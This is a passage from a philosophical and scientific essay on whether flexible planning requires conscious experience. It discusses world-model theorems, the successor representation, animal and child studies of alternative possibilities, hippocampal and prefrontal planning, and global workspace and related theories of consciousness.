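They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent,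 where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Its choices then fix an estimate of every transition probability, with an error no larger than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

An agent's choices can give an estimate of the true probability that a particular action in one state leads to another. Suppose that a gate opens on 80% of pushes. If an agent is half as successful as it could be at goals of depth 11, the estimate is within about 0.25 of the true probability. At depth 101, with the same relative success, the margin is 0.08.

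The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. The agent can turn left and push the gate 50 times, succeeding if the gate opens at most k times. Or it can turn right and do the same, succeeding if the gate opens more than k times. A capable agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches when k is about 40, which is 80% of 50, so the switching point shows roughly how often the gate opens.

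The result depends on the agent looking more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a model of this kind to be optimal at goals it must reach on its next step. Their main theorem therefore has little bearing on a rat deciding whether to press a lever for a pellet.

They tried their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the estimates were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Cifuentes (2026) has since relaxed the conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The result also holds for agents that see only part of their environment, and for agents that choose partly at random if their failure rate is below one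 half. It now requires competence at a much smaller range of goals.

The theorem covers any agent that meets its conditions, whatever the agent is made of, so in principle it bears on whether flexible planning needs represented possible states. But the agent itself may be unable to use the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown that the agent's policy, its rule for turning goals and past events into actions, encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions by looking up each action in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and history, without having to consider where the action would lead.

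Such an agent would not be a flexible planner, because every entry in its table is a response prepared in advance. The table would also be enormous. Ten possible sub-goals give 1,000 sequences of three, and there are about 2^1000 ways to offer a choice among those sequences. An agent of realistic size that handles new goals almost certainly has to combine pieces of knowledge when it needs them. This practical argument is a good reason to accept premise 1, but it goes beyond the theorem.

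### Predictions without simulation

An animal could avoid much of the work of planning by storing predictions ready-made. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a way of doing this in 1993, which researchers call the successor representation. For each action in each situation, the animal stores how many times it can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. If M is this expected number of visits, the value of an action is:

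Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

R(s′) is again the current value of state s′. The animal multiplies its stored expectation for each state by that state's value and adds up the results, without working through a chain of later choices as the planner does.

In the earlier example, the animal at the fork has food worth 10 on the left and water worth 6 on the right. If we ignore the discount for delay, it has stored one expected visit to food for going left and one to water for going right. Once it has eaten its fill and food is worth 0, the value of going left is 1 × 0 = 0 and the value of going right is 1 × 6 = 6, so it goes right at once, as a planner would, without simulating anything.

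Suppose each branch ends in a door and the animal is hungry again. The experimenter swaps the doors, so the left one opens onto water and the right one onto food. She carries the animal to each door and lets it go through. Back at the fork, a planner combines what it has just learned with its knowledge of the branches and goes right. The animal with the successor representation goes left, because it has not walked from the fork since the swap and still expects food there.

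Experience corrects this mistake only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.2, one disappointing visit lowers the expected visits to food on the left from 1 to 0.8 and raises the expected visits to water there from 0 to 0.2. The left branch is now worth 9.2. Further visits bring this value closer to 6 but never below it, and the animal still expects 6 on the right. The hungry animal will therefore keep going left to the water unless it sometimes tries the right branch at random.

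Even a change of value can mislead such an animal, because its expectations depend on what it used to do next. Before the fork it passes a nest box, which is worth 4 this time. It has always gone left at the fork, so it expects to reach food if it walks on. When food becomes worthless, the animal values walking on at 0 and settles for the nest box, although it could have had the water.

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) use simulated agents on a grid to demonstrate another weakness of the successor representation. An agent using it coped when the goal changed from one trial to the next, but often failed to intercept a goal that moved during a trial, because the agent had stored how much time it would spend in each place but not when it would be there.

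Brains may still use this kind of shortcut. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* reports successor-like activity in people who saw only part of a sequence of dots.

The successor representation doesn't refute premise 1, since a stored expectation of food is about a place the animal isn't in, and it helps the animal choose. But it shows that an animal can pass the devaluation test without simulating what would happen. Anyone who ties consciousness to simulating the future, and not just to having information about it, needs better evidence of simulation than that test provides.

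### One possibility or several

An agent can represent a possible event without representing it as merely possible. A goalkeeper might picture the ball going to his left and expect it there, or he might realise that it could go either way. If planning needs the second ability, fewer animals can plan.

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a test in which an experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and a child or ape tries to catch it. The exit is unpredictable, so the safe strategy is to put a hand under each one. As Seed and Dickerson report in *Future thinking*, two-year-olds did not do this consistently, but most older children did. Apes performed much like the two-year-olds. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in their studies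 spontaneously covered both exits, but all five later went back to covering one, which suggests that they had not understood why two hands were better. Elephants also did about as well as two-year-olds in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*.

The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey think young children and apes run a single simulation and treat the result as fact. A two-year-old imagines the reward coming out on the left, so she expects it there and puts her hand on that side. To do better, she would have to mark each outcome as merely possible, which would let her keep both in mind without contradicting herself.

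Their reading also fits a task with three cups. One prize is in a cup by itself, and another is in one of a pair of cups. A child who imagines the second prize in one of the pair, and takes this for fact, will think that two cups contain prizes. She should therefore choose the single cup only half the time, although it is the only one certain to hold a prize. Leahy, Carey and their co-workers found this pattern in children of about two and a half.

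However, a child may represent both outcomes at the tube and still not know what to do about them. Seed and Dickerson describe an experiment in which a toy mouse ran down a forked slide and children aged three to five could put out mats to catch it. Only a minority put out two mats, although the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. Apes may also not understand tubes, since chimpanzees have expected food dropped into a slanted tube to fall straight down.

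Uncertainty seems to cause some of the difficulty. Redshaw and Suddendorf cite an experiment by other researchers in which chimpanzees covered two exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards fell through two parallel tubes, but on only 3.4% when one reward fell unpredictably through one of them. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* reports a similar difference in children. Both conditions required the same hand movement, so clumsiness can't explain the whole difference.

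Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, made the task easier. Each of their 15 chimpanzees had food on two platforms and had practised holding both steady. A human competitor then dropped a stone through a tube, and if it hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding, the food rolled out of reach. With a straight tube, the stone could hit only one of the platforms, but with a forked tube it could hit either. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one.

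Redshaw and Suddendorf are unconvinced. They note that the chimpanzees often held both platforms when there was no need to, and that the forked tube may have drawn attention to both pieces of food by pointing at them. An animal that wants both rewards may protect both without understanding that the stone will go either left or right. By their count, which includes one more animal, eight of 16 chimpanzees held both platforms on the first trial with the forked tube, and seven of 16 with the straight one. Such similar results are hard to reconcile with immediate insight, though Engelmann and colleagues also found no sign of learning during the test.

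In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept that the second exit might have attracted attention. They point to an earlier experiment without this problem, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they found a reward in the first box. They also report that chimpanzees failed a task that offered a guaranteed reward and a merely possible one. In another version of the tube task, which compared individuals with pairs, over half of the chimpanzees covered both ends on their own. The evidence about chimpanzees is therefore mixed, and the early failures no longer look like evidence of a firm limit on the species.

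Planning may require less than the forked-tube task does. Engelmann and colleagues distinguish thinking about what one could do from thinking about what could happen regardless of what one does. A driver choosing between two roads can imagine taking the first, note how good that would be, and then imagine taking the second. She decides which road she takes, so she never has to prepare for both. A creature that runs one simulation for each action could choose this way, provided that its actions have fairly predictable results.

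In the forked-tube task, a single action has two possible results. The planner's formula allows for this by giving each result a probability, and an animal might weigh the results in a similar way without grasping that exactly one of them will happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that animals may represent alternative possibilities without representing the relation between them. An animal that fails the task might therefore still be capable of simpler planning, but it could not make the contingency plans that people make when they pack both sunglasses and a raincoat.

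### Possible paths in the brain

Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence of represented possibilities. Many cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, some of these cells may fire in quick succession in an order that traces a path, which researchers call replay. *Wandering tales* describes an experiment in which rats explored an area with 36 locations and learned which one contained a reward. The rats could return to it by routes they had not taken before, and hippocampal activity traced paths before they moved.

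Replay does not always preview the rat's next journey. *Wandering tales* notes that it can run backwards along an old path or through places the rat has not visited. Replay might help the animal learn from the past, update stored predictions after a change such as the swapped doors, or try out actions. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a neural network that could pause to sample imagined sequences of actions. It learned to pause when doing so improved its behaviour, and its imagined sequences resembled replay in rodents.

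In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found a much faster pattern in rats approaching a fork in a maze. Activity sometimes alternated between cells representing the left arm and cells representing the right, switching arms with each cycle of about 125 milliseconds, or eight times a second. This happened even while the rats were running, without the pauses and head movements that researchers associate with deliberation. Individual cells were more likely to fire only on every other cycle when the rats were approaching the fork than when they were returning from it. Of 141 periods of regular alternation, 93 were unlikely to have arisen by chance.

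The rat went on to choose only one of the two arms, so its brain had also represented a path that it did not take on that run. This is about as close as anyone has come to seeing an animal represent two possible futures. *Thinking about possibilities* takes such findings to suggest that even relatively simple mammalian brains can represent alternatives in their immediate surroundings. But the rats already knew both arms, and the activity may partly have reflected memories of them. The activity also did not reliably predict which way a rat would turn. One might expect this if the brain represented the options and another process made the choice, but the rats may not have used these representations at all.

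Jensen and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can plan without going through the options one at a time. Earlier recordings from mice and monkeys had shown that different groups of prefrontal cells simultaneously represent different steps of a coming sequence. In the theory, each cell represents being in a certain place after a certain number of steps. Cells excite each other if their places could belong to the same journey, and inhibit each other if they represent different places at the same step. The network receives information about where the agent is and where rewards will be at each step. Activity first spreads over many possible futures, then settles on a single path. Jensen and colleagues treat this as a kind of inference, similar to how the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object.

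To see whether such an arrangement would arise by itself, they trained networks to choose good actions in environments where the reward in each place changed from moment to moment. The training did not require the networks to represent the distant future, but they learned to do so. The connections between cells for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the environment, compared with 0.72 for other environments. However, networks trained to reach a fixed or moving goal did not reliably develop explicit representations of the future. Premise 1 may therefore hold only for more demanding problems, at least if it requires the agent to represent each future step separately.

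In comments published with *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a reviewer of the first version objected that information about future rewards may already contain most of the plan. This seems fair for a real brain, which has to work out where and when rewards will appear. It weakens the point about representation less, because the network still has to find a path that connects those rewards. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) also derives the simultaneous representation of several steps from a theory of planning as inference, so the idea doesn't depend on the details of Jensen's network. Experiments have not yet directly confirmed that the brain plans in the way either theory describes.

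The arguments so far concern representation, not experience. Kelvin's machine models the tides without experiencing them, and the theorem applies to anything that behaves competently enough. Schlosser, who defends the need for representations, adds that an agent need not consider their contents consciously. He uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. The cook may be thinking about something else, but his belief about the spice still explains why he adds it. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025), an account of Jensen's work for general readers, describes most of our minute-to-minute decisions as largely unconscious, though it offers no evidence for this. Someone who accepts premise 1 can therefore still deny that the driver experienced the full car park, unless the way she used the representation required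 her to experience it.

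## Whether planning needs a common inner space that is conscious

People often talk about planning as if it happened in a space, saying that they look ahead, turn a problem over, or keep a second option at the back of their minds. The American psychologist Julian Jaynes built a theory of consciousness on this way of talking. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, he argued that the main feature of consciousness is a "mind-space" that people create by describing mental events in words borrowed from the physical world. When someone says she "sees" the answer to a problem, for example, the word suggests a space to see it in. An imagined self, which Jaynes called the analog "I", moves through this space much as the body moves through the world.

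Jaynes gave the example of a walker at a fork who knows that one path takes longer. She can imagine herself walking down it to judge whether the views are worth the extra time. Jaynes thought that she could not do this without consciousness, and the driver who imagines a full car park seems to be doing much the same thing.

Jaynes thought that consciousness leads to better decisions and that people need it to imagine themselves on a path, but he did not think they need it to deal with new problems. He cited an experiment from 1901 in which Karl Marbe asked professors to lift two identical-looking weights and say which was heavier. They were conscious of the task and the weights, but could find no experience of making the judgement. Jaynes even believed that people in early civilisations had no mind-space, and that when habit failed them, they hallucinated voices, which they took for gods,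 telling them what to do. His evidence included the older parts of the *Iliad*, in which gods make the decisions and nobody introspects. This evidence is weak, since a poet may not describe introspection, and Jaynes explained some of the passages that didn't fit as later additions.

Jaynes also used the word "consciousness" narrowly. He denied that sense perception requires it, because otherwise white blood cells, which sense bacteria, would have to count as conscious. Seeing the barrier is phenomenally conscious in Block's sense, but Jaynes would not call it conscious. His account of mind-space describes how planning seems to the planner and explains little about how the brain makes plans. Premise 2 of the three-step argument concerns whether the information that goes into a plan has to come together.

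### Why a new plan might draw on anything

The best-known argument that planning needs a conscious common space comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) introduce this problem with a story of Dennett's. A robot has to fetch an object from a room before a bomb goes off, but the object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot to work out every consequence of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still listing things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

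Philosophers call this the frame problem. An agent has to use the right knowledge in a new situation without examining everything it knows, and nobody can say in advance which knowledge that will be. The driver's memory of crowded Saturdays became relevant to finding her way only when she considered a route that ended at the back of the shop.

In Baars's theory, many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, which can then respond. The driver's brain might work like this. The sight of the barrier wins first, and a process that stores the layout of the town responds by proposing the next left. Once the workspace has broadcast this proposal, a memory of the car park becomes urgent and wins the next round. The process that stores the layout doesn't need any information about parking,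 and the memory doesn't need a way to monitor other processes for plans it might affect. But if the proposal had stayed within the process that made it, the memory could not have stopped her from turning left.

The workspace holds only one content at a time, but many processes work in parallel to select it. Shanahan and Baars compare this with seeing an elephant in an inkblot. A process that is always checking for elephants can respond when it detects one, so the viewer doesn't have to consider a face, a butterfly and an elephant in turn.

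This doesn't fully solve the frame problem, since each process still has to judge how relevant its own information is. Shanahan and Baars discuss computer programs that search a large memory for useful analogies. In one program, ARCS, computing time on a serial machine can grow in proportion to n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored situations and m is the number of statements in the largest, so doubling the number of situations can quadruple the time. Shanahan and Baars concede that ARCS gives their argument only modest support, because the frame problem involves a very large n. Another program, MAC/FAC, does better by using a quick, rough comparison to select a few candidates for careful comparison. A brain probably needs a similar rough filter, which broadcasting doesn't provide.

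Shanahan and Baars's reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor also makes it harder to argue that a workspace is necessary. Fodor thought a person's beliefs were far too numerous to search. Shanahan and Baars point out that a computer can find an item in a well-organised store of n items in about log₂ n steps, which is only about 30 steps for a billion items. They don't think brains organise memories this way, and looking up a known item is easier than recognising that an unexpected one matters. But the example suggests that a planner of a different design might find what it needs without a workspace. Shanahan and Baars conclude only that consciousness may go together with a solution to the frame problem in biological brains, and they do not extend this claim to every possible planner.

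### A robot that looks before it turns

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, built a working model of how a workspace might help an agent plan. He combined Baars's global workspace theory with the hypothesis that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Nearly 40,000 artificial neurons controlled a simulated robot, which stood among three coloured cylinders and could see only one at a time. Before each run, Shanahan used a training script to teach the robot which turns to consider when it saw a green cylinder, what it would see after each turn, and that red cylinders were bad and blue ones good.

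The robot responds to what its camera detects through two routes. A fast route leads from the camera to the motor areas, which produce candidate actions. Each action has a salience, a number that measures the strength of the robot's tendency to take it, and a veto blocks even the most salient action until its salience is high enough. Meanwhile, a slower route through the workspace predicts what the camera would detect after the action, and this prediction raises or lowers the action's salience.

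| Cycle | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | A green cylinder comes into view. |
| 4 | One motor area recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. Turning right is more salient, but the veto blocks it. |
| 7 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder. One association area links it to a red cylinder and another to a blue one. |
| 8 | The red cylinder enters the workspace. |
| 11–13 | "Punish" neurons fire. Turning right loses salience, and turning left takes the lead. |
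| 16 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder again. |
| 20 | The blue cylinder enters the workspace, and "reward" neurons fire. |
| 22–23 | The veto lifts, and the robot turns left. |

The episode took about 17 seconds. A purely reactive robot would have immediately turned right and ended up facing the red cylinder. Shanahan's robot can also look several actions ahead, because each predicted image can call up another. But it overlooks many possible plans and can backtrack only crudely when a line of thought fails.

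The run shows that little of the planning has to take place in the workspace. The association areas predict the red and blue cylinders before either image enters the workspace. The two images are never there together, and the robot compares the actions by their salience, which it computes outside the workspace. For a choice this simple, Shanahan could have connected each prediction directly to the reward and punish neurons and left out the workspace. The workspace becomes more useful when the robot looks further ahead, because the imagined red cylinder then has to reach whichever area can predict what could come next.

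Shanahan says the information his workspace broadcasts can be considered "conscious", but he puts the word in scare quotes. He thinks the robot's surroundings and behaviour are too limited for anyone to take the word literally, though he suggests the literal reading might be harder to reject for a humanoid robot with 100,000 cortical regions instead of six. He later describes the system in *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind* as very small and simple. It shows that simulation and a workspace can work together, but he doesn't use it to argue that planners must be conscious.

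### One space or several

Evidence that planning involves several brain areas would not count against Premise 2, because the premise doesn't require plans to be formed in a single place. Shanahan compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network, which could consist of long-range connections between many regions. A better objection is that separate processes could select a plan without making their contents available to one another.

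Suppose one process in the driver's brain estimates how long each route will take and another estimates the chance of parking. Each scores every route, and she takes the route with the highest total. She could choose the ring road this way without either process receiving the other's information. The method works well as long as the considerations are independent. But suppose she remembers that a friend who lives behind the shop would let her park in his drive. The full car park no longer matters, so the low score for parking is wrong. To correct it, the process that produced it needs the information about the friend. New plans often depend on combinations like this one, which nobody could have prepared for, and this is the best reason to accept something like premise 2.

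Processes might also exchange information directly. Connecting every pair of 1,000 processes would take 499,500 links, while connecting each one to a workspace would take 1,000. Adding another process would take 1,000 new links without a workspace and one with it. Shanahan and Baars list the ease of adding processes among the advantages of a workspace. This might help explain why brains evolved to have one, but it doesn't make a workspace necessary, since half a million links is not many for a brain with trillions of synapses.

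A more serious difficulty is that planning may need only a common space of its own, in which the processes that deal with places, goals and rewards share information with each other but not with the rest of the brain. In Jensen's theory of the prefrontal cortex, for example, a single network settles on a path once it has information about where the agent is and where the rewards will be. Such a network might satisfy premise 2, but according to global workspace theory its contents would not be conscious unless they were also available to speech, memory and other systems.

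Defenders of the argument can reply that the driver might need any of her knowledge, including what she knows about her friends, so no space reserved for navigation would be large enough. This reply seems right for open-ended human planning, but it is much less convincing for a rat choosing between two arms of a maze, because an experimenter can list in advance nearly everything relevant to the rat's choice.

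### Whether availability is experience

Suppose the driver's plan did pass through a global workspace. In Baars's theory, the brain processes information consciously if the workspace broadcasts it and unconsciously if it stays within the specialised processes. For mammals, this comes close to saying that being conscious of something just is having it broadcast. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a version of the theory based on long-range connections in the brain. Shanahan and Baars describe an experiment in which Dehaene and his co-workers briefly showed people words and used other images to hide some of them. The hidden words activated only visual areas concerned with words. When people saw the same words consciously, the words also produced widespread activity in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Sounds, touches and other stimuli likewise produce only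 local responses in the cortex during deep sleep, general anaesthesia and similar states.

These results are good evidence that people can report what their brains have broadcast. They are weaker evidence that broadcasting is experience, because researchers usually learn what people experience from their reports, and people can report only what they have access to. Some of the widespread activity may also come from preparing to answer. The experiments also concern words on a screen. Even if a word has to be broadcast for a person to see it, the driver's brain may not broadcast every route she rejects.

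Some workspace theorists limit their claim to access. Shanahan (2005) takes the capacity for access consciousness to be roughly co-extensive with having a global workspace. If so, a workspace would give the driver access to the full car park, but premise 3 would need a further argument to show that she experiences it.

Block has also suggested that people can experience more than they can access. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, compare his view to a lottery in which many pieces of information could become accessible but only a few win. In experiments, people seem to experience more of a display than they can report. This is compatible with premise 3, which requires only that everything in the common space is experienced. But if Block is right, experience is not the same thing as being in the workspace, so defenders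 of premise 3 lose the simplest explanation of why the two should go together.

Other theorists think that availability is not enough for consciousness. *Consciousness: the radical plasticity thesis* (Cleeremans, 2008) discusses a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, the network had to answer "Roberto". Nothing in its input indicated anyone's nationality, but some of its internal units came to represent it. The network used nationality without knowing that it did so. Cleeremans argues that conscious experience occurs if and only if a system has learned about its own representations, which might involve a second network that observes the first.

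A workspace makes a representation available to other processes, but these could use it without representing it as a representation, just as Hinton's network used nationality. For example, the process that retrieves the driver's memory of the car park can respond to a proposed route without representing the proposal as one of her thoughts. If Cleeremans is right, the common space in premise 2 is therefore not enough for experience. He also asks of his own theory why a representation of a representation should be conscious if an ordinary one isn't. He answers that representing a representation informs the agent about its own internal states. This helps explain how the driver could know what she is thinking, but it doesn't obviously explain why thinking it feels like anything.

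Dennett denies that anything remains to be explained. As Cleeremans summarises his view, the contents of experience are simply the representations that have come to dominate processing. The driver then experiences the full car park because her representation of it came to dominate her deliberations and changed her mind. Someone who accepts this view can easily accept premise 3. But the workspace experiments don't establish his view, since people who disagree with Dennett expect the same results.

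### Generating what is absent

The second argument for premise 3 is that a possible state is by definition one that the planner doesn't perceive as actual, so the brain has to produce its own representation of it. If producing representations of absent things is what consciousness does, a planner will be conscious of the futures it considers.

Kanai and colleagues support this idea with the case of DF, who could post a letter through a slot only while she could see it, and with experiments on conditioned blinking. In these experiments, people hear a tone and then feel a puff of air on the eye. If the tone overlaps with the puff, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection, but if there is a gap between the two, they apparently learn only if they are aware of the connection. Kanai and colleagues infer that consciousness bridges the gap by keeping information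 about the tone available.

However, knowing that a puff follows the tone is different from continuing to experience the tone during the silence, and the learning may depend only on the knowledge. Kanai and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which people used working memory without awareness. If those studies are right, the brain can sometimes hold information about absent things unconsciously.

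Kanai and colleagues explain generating information with the example of a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into an image. Training makes the output resemble the input closely. The decoder can then work alone, turning a new list of numbers into an image of something that was not in the training data. Kanai and colleagues associate consciousness with the decoder's expansion of the list, not with the encoder's compression. They think the equivalent in the brain is the signals that higher areas send down to sensory areas to predict their activity. In their view, this also happens in ordinary perception, so the driver's internal model produces her experience of the barrier, and the light reaching her eyes supplies the detail.

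Kanai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. The strong version identifies consciousness with the generation of counterfactual information, so any machine that generates such information is conscious, even if it is simple to build. They leave this version open, though they recognise that many readers will find it unlikely. The weak version says that a function associated with conscious experience is to generate and maintain representations of things that are not present. They take it to predict that tasks which need such representations depend on consciousness, and they expect these tasks to include model-based choice.

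But they also restate the weak version as the claim that a system must generate information to perform tasks that depend on consciousness. That is the converse of what the three-step argument needs. Every conscious task might require generated information even though the brain also generates plenty of information unconsciously, just as every fire needs oxygen even though rooms without fires contain oxygen too. The strong version would close this gap, but it has less support. As Shanahan observes about simulation in general, the hypothesis might explain what conscious thoughts are about, but not what distinguishes conscious from unconscious brain activity.

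Another problem is that Kanai and colleagues describe generation as producing *sensory* representations from an internal model, and flexible planning doesn't obviously need these. The driver has to represent that the car park will be full, but she doesn't have to picture it. Juliani and colleagues note that many artificial planners have one component that compresses observations into abstract states and another that predicts how these states will change. Such a system can compare futures without turning them back into images. So even if generating sensory detail were sufficient for experience, a planner wouldn't have to generate any. The theory could also count compressed predictions as generated information, but then the expansion from compressed to sensory form could no longer be what makes a representation conscious.

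It is also hard to say objectively when a system is generating information. Kanai and colleagues suggest that expansion from a few dimensions to many might be the essence of it, but admit that it would be difficult to tell which part of an arbitrary network was the decoder. An observer can call one part the decoder because she knows what the numbers stand for. But if the network's experience depends on which part is the decoder, that has to be a fact about the network, independent of her interpretation. They call for further work on this, and until somebody does it, we can't use the strong version to determine exactly which systems are conscious.

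### Looking far ahead and staying in control

The neuroscientist Karl Friston connects consciousness with one kind of absent state, the future consequences of the agent's own actions. In a 2018 essay, he argued that all living things make inferences in a broad sense, because they behave in ways that keep them within the states in which they can survive. He proposed that only inferences with temporal depth amount to consciousness, meaning those that reach beyond the present to what would happen if the agent acted in one way or another. On his account, a self-conscious system has to infer the consequences of its own actions, and he went so far as to say that consciousness consists in inference of this kind.

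The requirement follows fairly naturally from active inference, his theory of behaviour. Kanai and colleagues explain that the theory treats an agent's future actions much like the hidden causes of what it perceives. The agent infers what it will do, which requires considering where its possible actions would lead. Planning is therefore central to the mind of any creature that can choose.

Yet it is easy to build a model that predicts far into the future. A heating controller, for example, could predict a house's temperature one minute ahead from its present temperature, the weather forecast and whether the heating is on. It could predict a full day by repeating this short calculation 1,440 times. It could do this for a hundred heating schedules and choose the cheapest one that keeps the house warm. Such a controller would predict the consequences of its own actions much further ahead than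 a rat in a maze probably does, but this gives us hardly any reason to think that it would experience tomorrow's temperatures.

Friston's supporters could answer that the controller doesn't maintain its own existence, has no model of itself as the thing that acts, and plans for only one narrow purpose. These are reasonable differences, but if temporal depth produces consciousness only in a system that keeps itself alive and models itself, then planning alone doesn't require consciousness. The more modest claim, that a self-conscious system must look ahead, doesn't imply that everything that looks ahead is self-conscious.

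The missing element might be control over the simulation. Baldassarre and Granato (2019), in *Representation Internal-Manipulation (RIM)*, propose that consciousness centres on the goal-directed manipulation of internal representations. They describe four operations: decomposition, composition, abstraction and specification. The driver might break her usual route into stretches of road, join some of them to the ring road, think of the result as "the long way round", and then fill in which exit to take. These operations let people adapt their goals, plans and ideas of objects, and the proposal gives a good account of what makes human planning flexible.

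Baldassarre and Granato also try to explain why the process comes with experience. They suggest that people have a sense of agency over their own imagination, which they call manipulation agency. People control the simulated world, and they perceive and feel it vividly through the same mechanisms they use for the real one. According to the theory, this control and vividness together give rise to subjective experience. The theory is about humans, and it might not apply to a machine that manipulated its representations without perceptual or emotional mechanisms.

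The explanation seems partly circular, because feeling an imagined scene vividly is already an experience. Calling the mechanisms perceptual and emotional doesn't help by itself, since brains also process much perceptual information unconsciously. The appeal to control is weak for a different reason. People experience most dreams without being able to direct them, and Kanai and colleagues point out that dreams feel more vivid than deliberate imagination. Control may well explain why a plan feels like one's own work, but experience evidently doesn't require control.

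### Combining the theories

Each theory leaves something out, so they might do better together. Juliani and colleagues, who include Kanai, combine the global workspace and information generation theories with attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed. According to Graziano's theory, a person is aware because her brain has a simplified model of its own attention. In the combined system, a generator produces coherent sequences of imagined events. The workspace selects, holds and broadcasts parts of these sequences. The attention schema tracks the system's attention and adjusts it to suit the system's needs.

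Combining the three theories deals with some of the objections to each one. A workspace makes the images a generator produces available for reasoning, and the attention schema gives the system some of the knowledge of its own states that Cleeremans thinks it needs. Juliani and colleagues argue that all three parts are necessary for what the psychologist Endel Tulving called mental time travel, in which a person projects herself into a past or future event while knowing that she is imagining it.

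They place mental time travel at the top of a scale with four levels. At the lowest level, an agent learns only from what is happening to it. An agent capable of replay can also go over past events. With preplay, it can simulate actions it has never taken, but only in familiar surroundings and for familiar tasks. Mental time travel extends this simulation to surroundings and tasks the agent has never encountered, as when people imagined flying to the moon long before anyone could.

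The scale is a problem for the three-step argument. The driver has never taken this detour, but she is going shopping in a town she knows, so her plan needs only preplay. Juliani and colleagues expect a system with a generator and a workspace to manage at least a strong form of preplay without any attention schema. They also think rats are unlikely to experience preplay consciously, because the sequences run at least ten times faster than real movement. Speed is not very strong evidence, since some of the London taxi drivers described imagining a drive at high speed. But if Juliani and colleagues are right about the rats, an animal can simulate new actions without experiencing the simulation, and premise 3 is false for at least some planners.

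Defenders of the argument could reserve the term "flexible planning" for mental time travel. Planning would then involve awareness, but largely because Tulving included awareness in his definition of mental time travel. An agent that prepared for an unfamiliar task without any sense of projecting itself into the future would not count as a mental time traveller, however good its plan was. Juliani and colleagues treat mental time travel as strong evidence of access consciousness, but don't take its absence to show that an agent isn't conscious.

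They also restrict their conclusions to access consciousness. They say that phenomenal consciousness by definition has no functional role in behaviour, and they support this by appealing to imaginary beings that act just like us without experiencing anything. This claim is too strong, since Block's definition leaves open whether experience has such a role. The driver's experience of the imagined car park might be part of what makes the information available to her, or it might be a by-product of making it available. Combining the three theories gives a fuller account of the mechanisms she could be using, but it doesn't favour either possibility.

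## Whether outcomes must be felt to be compared

The formula for model-based control includes a term, R(s′), for what a future state is worth to the agent now. A real animal needs some way to assign this value, and it has to compare things that have little in common. The driver's choice of road depends on ten extra minutes, the nuisance of a full car park and perhaps the cost of petrol. Some theorists think she can weigh these against each other only because each feels good or bad to some degree. If they are right, this is a new reason to accept premise 3, because a planner without conscious experience would have no way to prefer one future to another, however many it could represent.

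This argument from value has three premises of its own:

A. To choose between possible outcomes of different kinds, a planner must rank them.

B. The ranking must reflect the planner's present needs.

C. Only feeling can supply such a ranking.

Premise A is hard to deny if ranking doesn't require a single scale. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe a foraging bee that must choose between nectar and pollen while saving energy, avoiding predators and deciding when to fly home. A fixed order of priorities would be too rigid for her, but Klein and Barron also doubt that she should combine everything into one number. She could keep a separate estimate for each goal and settle conflicts with rules of thumb, such as continuing her current task unless there is a compelling reason to switch.

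Premise B is plausible too, because an animal that ignored its thirst when choosing where to go would soon be in trouble. But the premise needs a qualification, since people often plan for needs they don't have yet, such as when someone who has just finished lunch buys food for supper. Most of the disagreement is about premise C.

### Thirsty rats and sugar water

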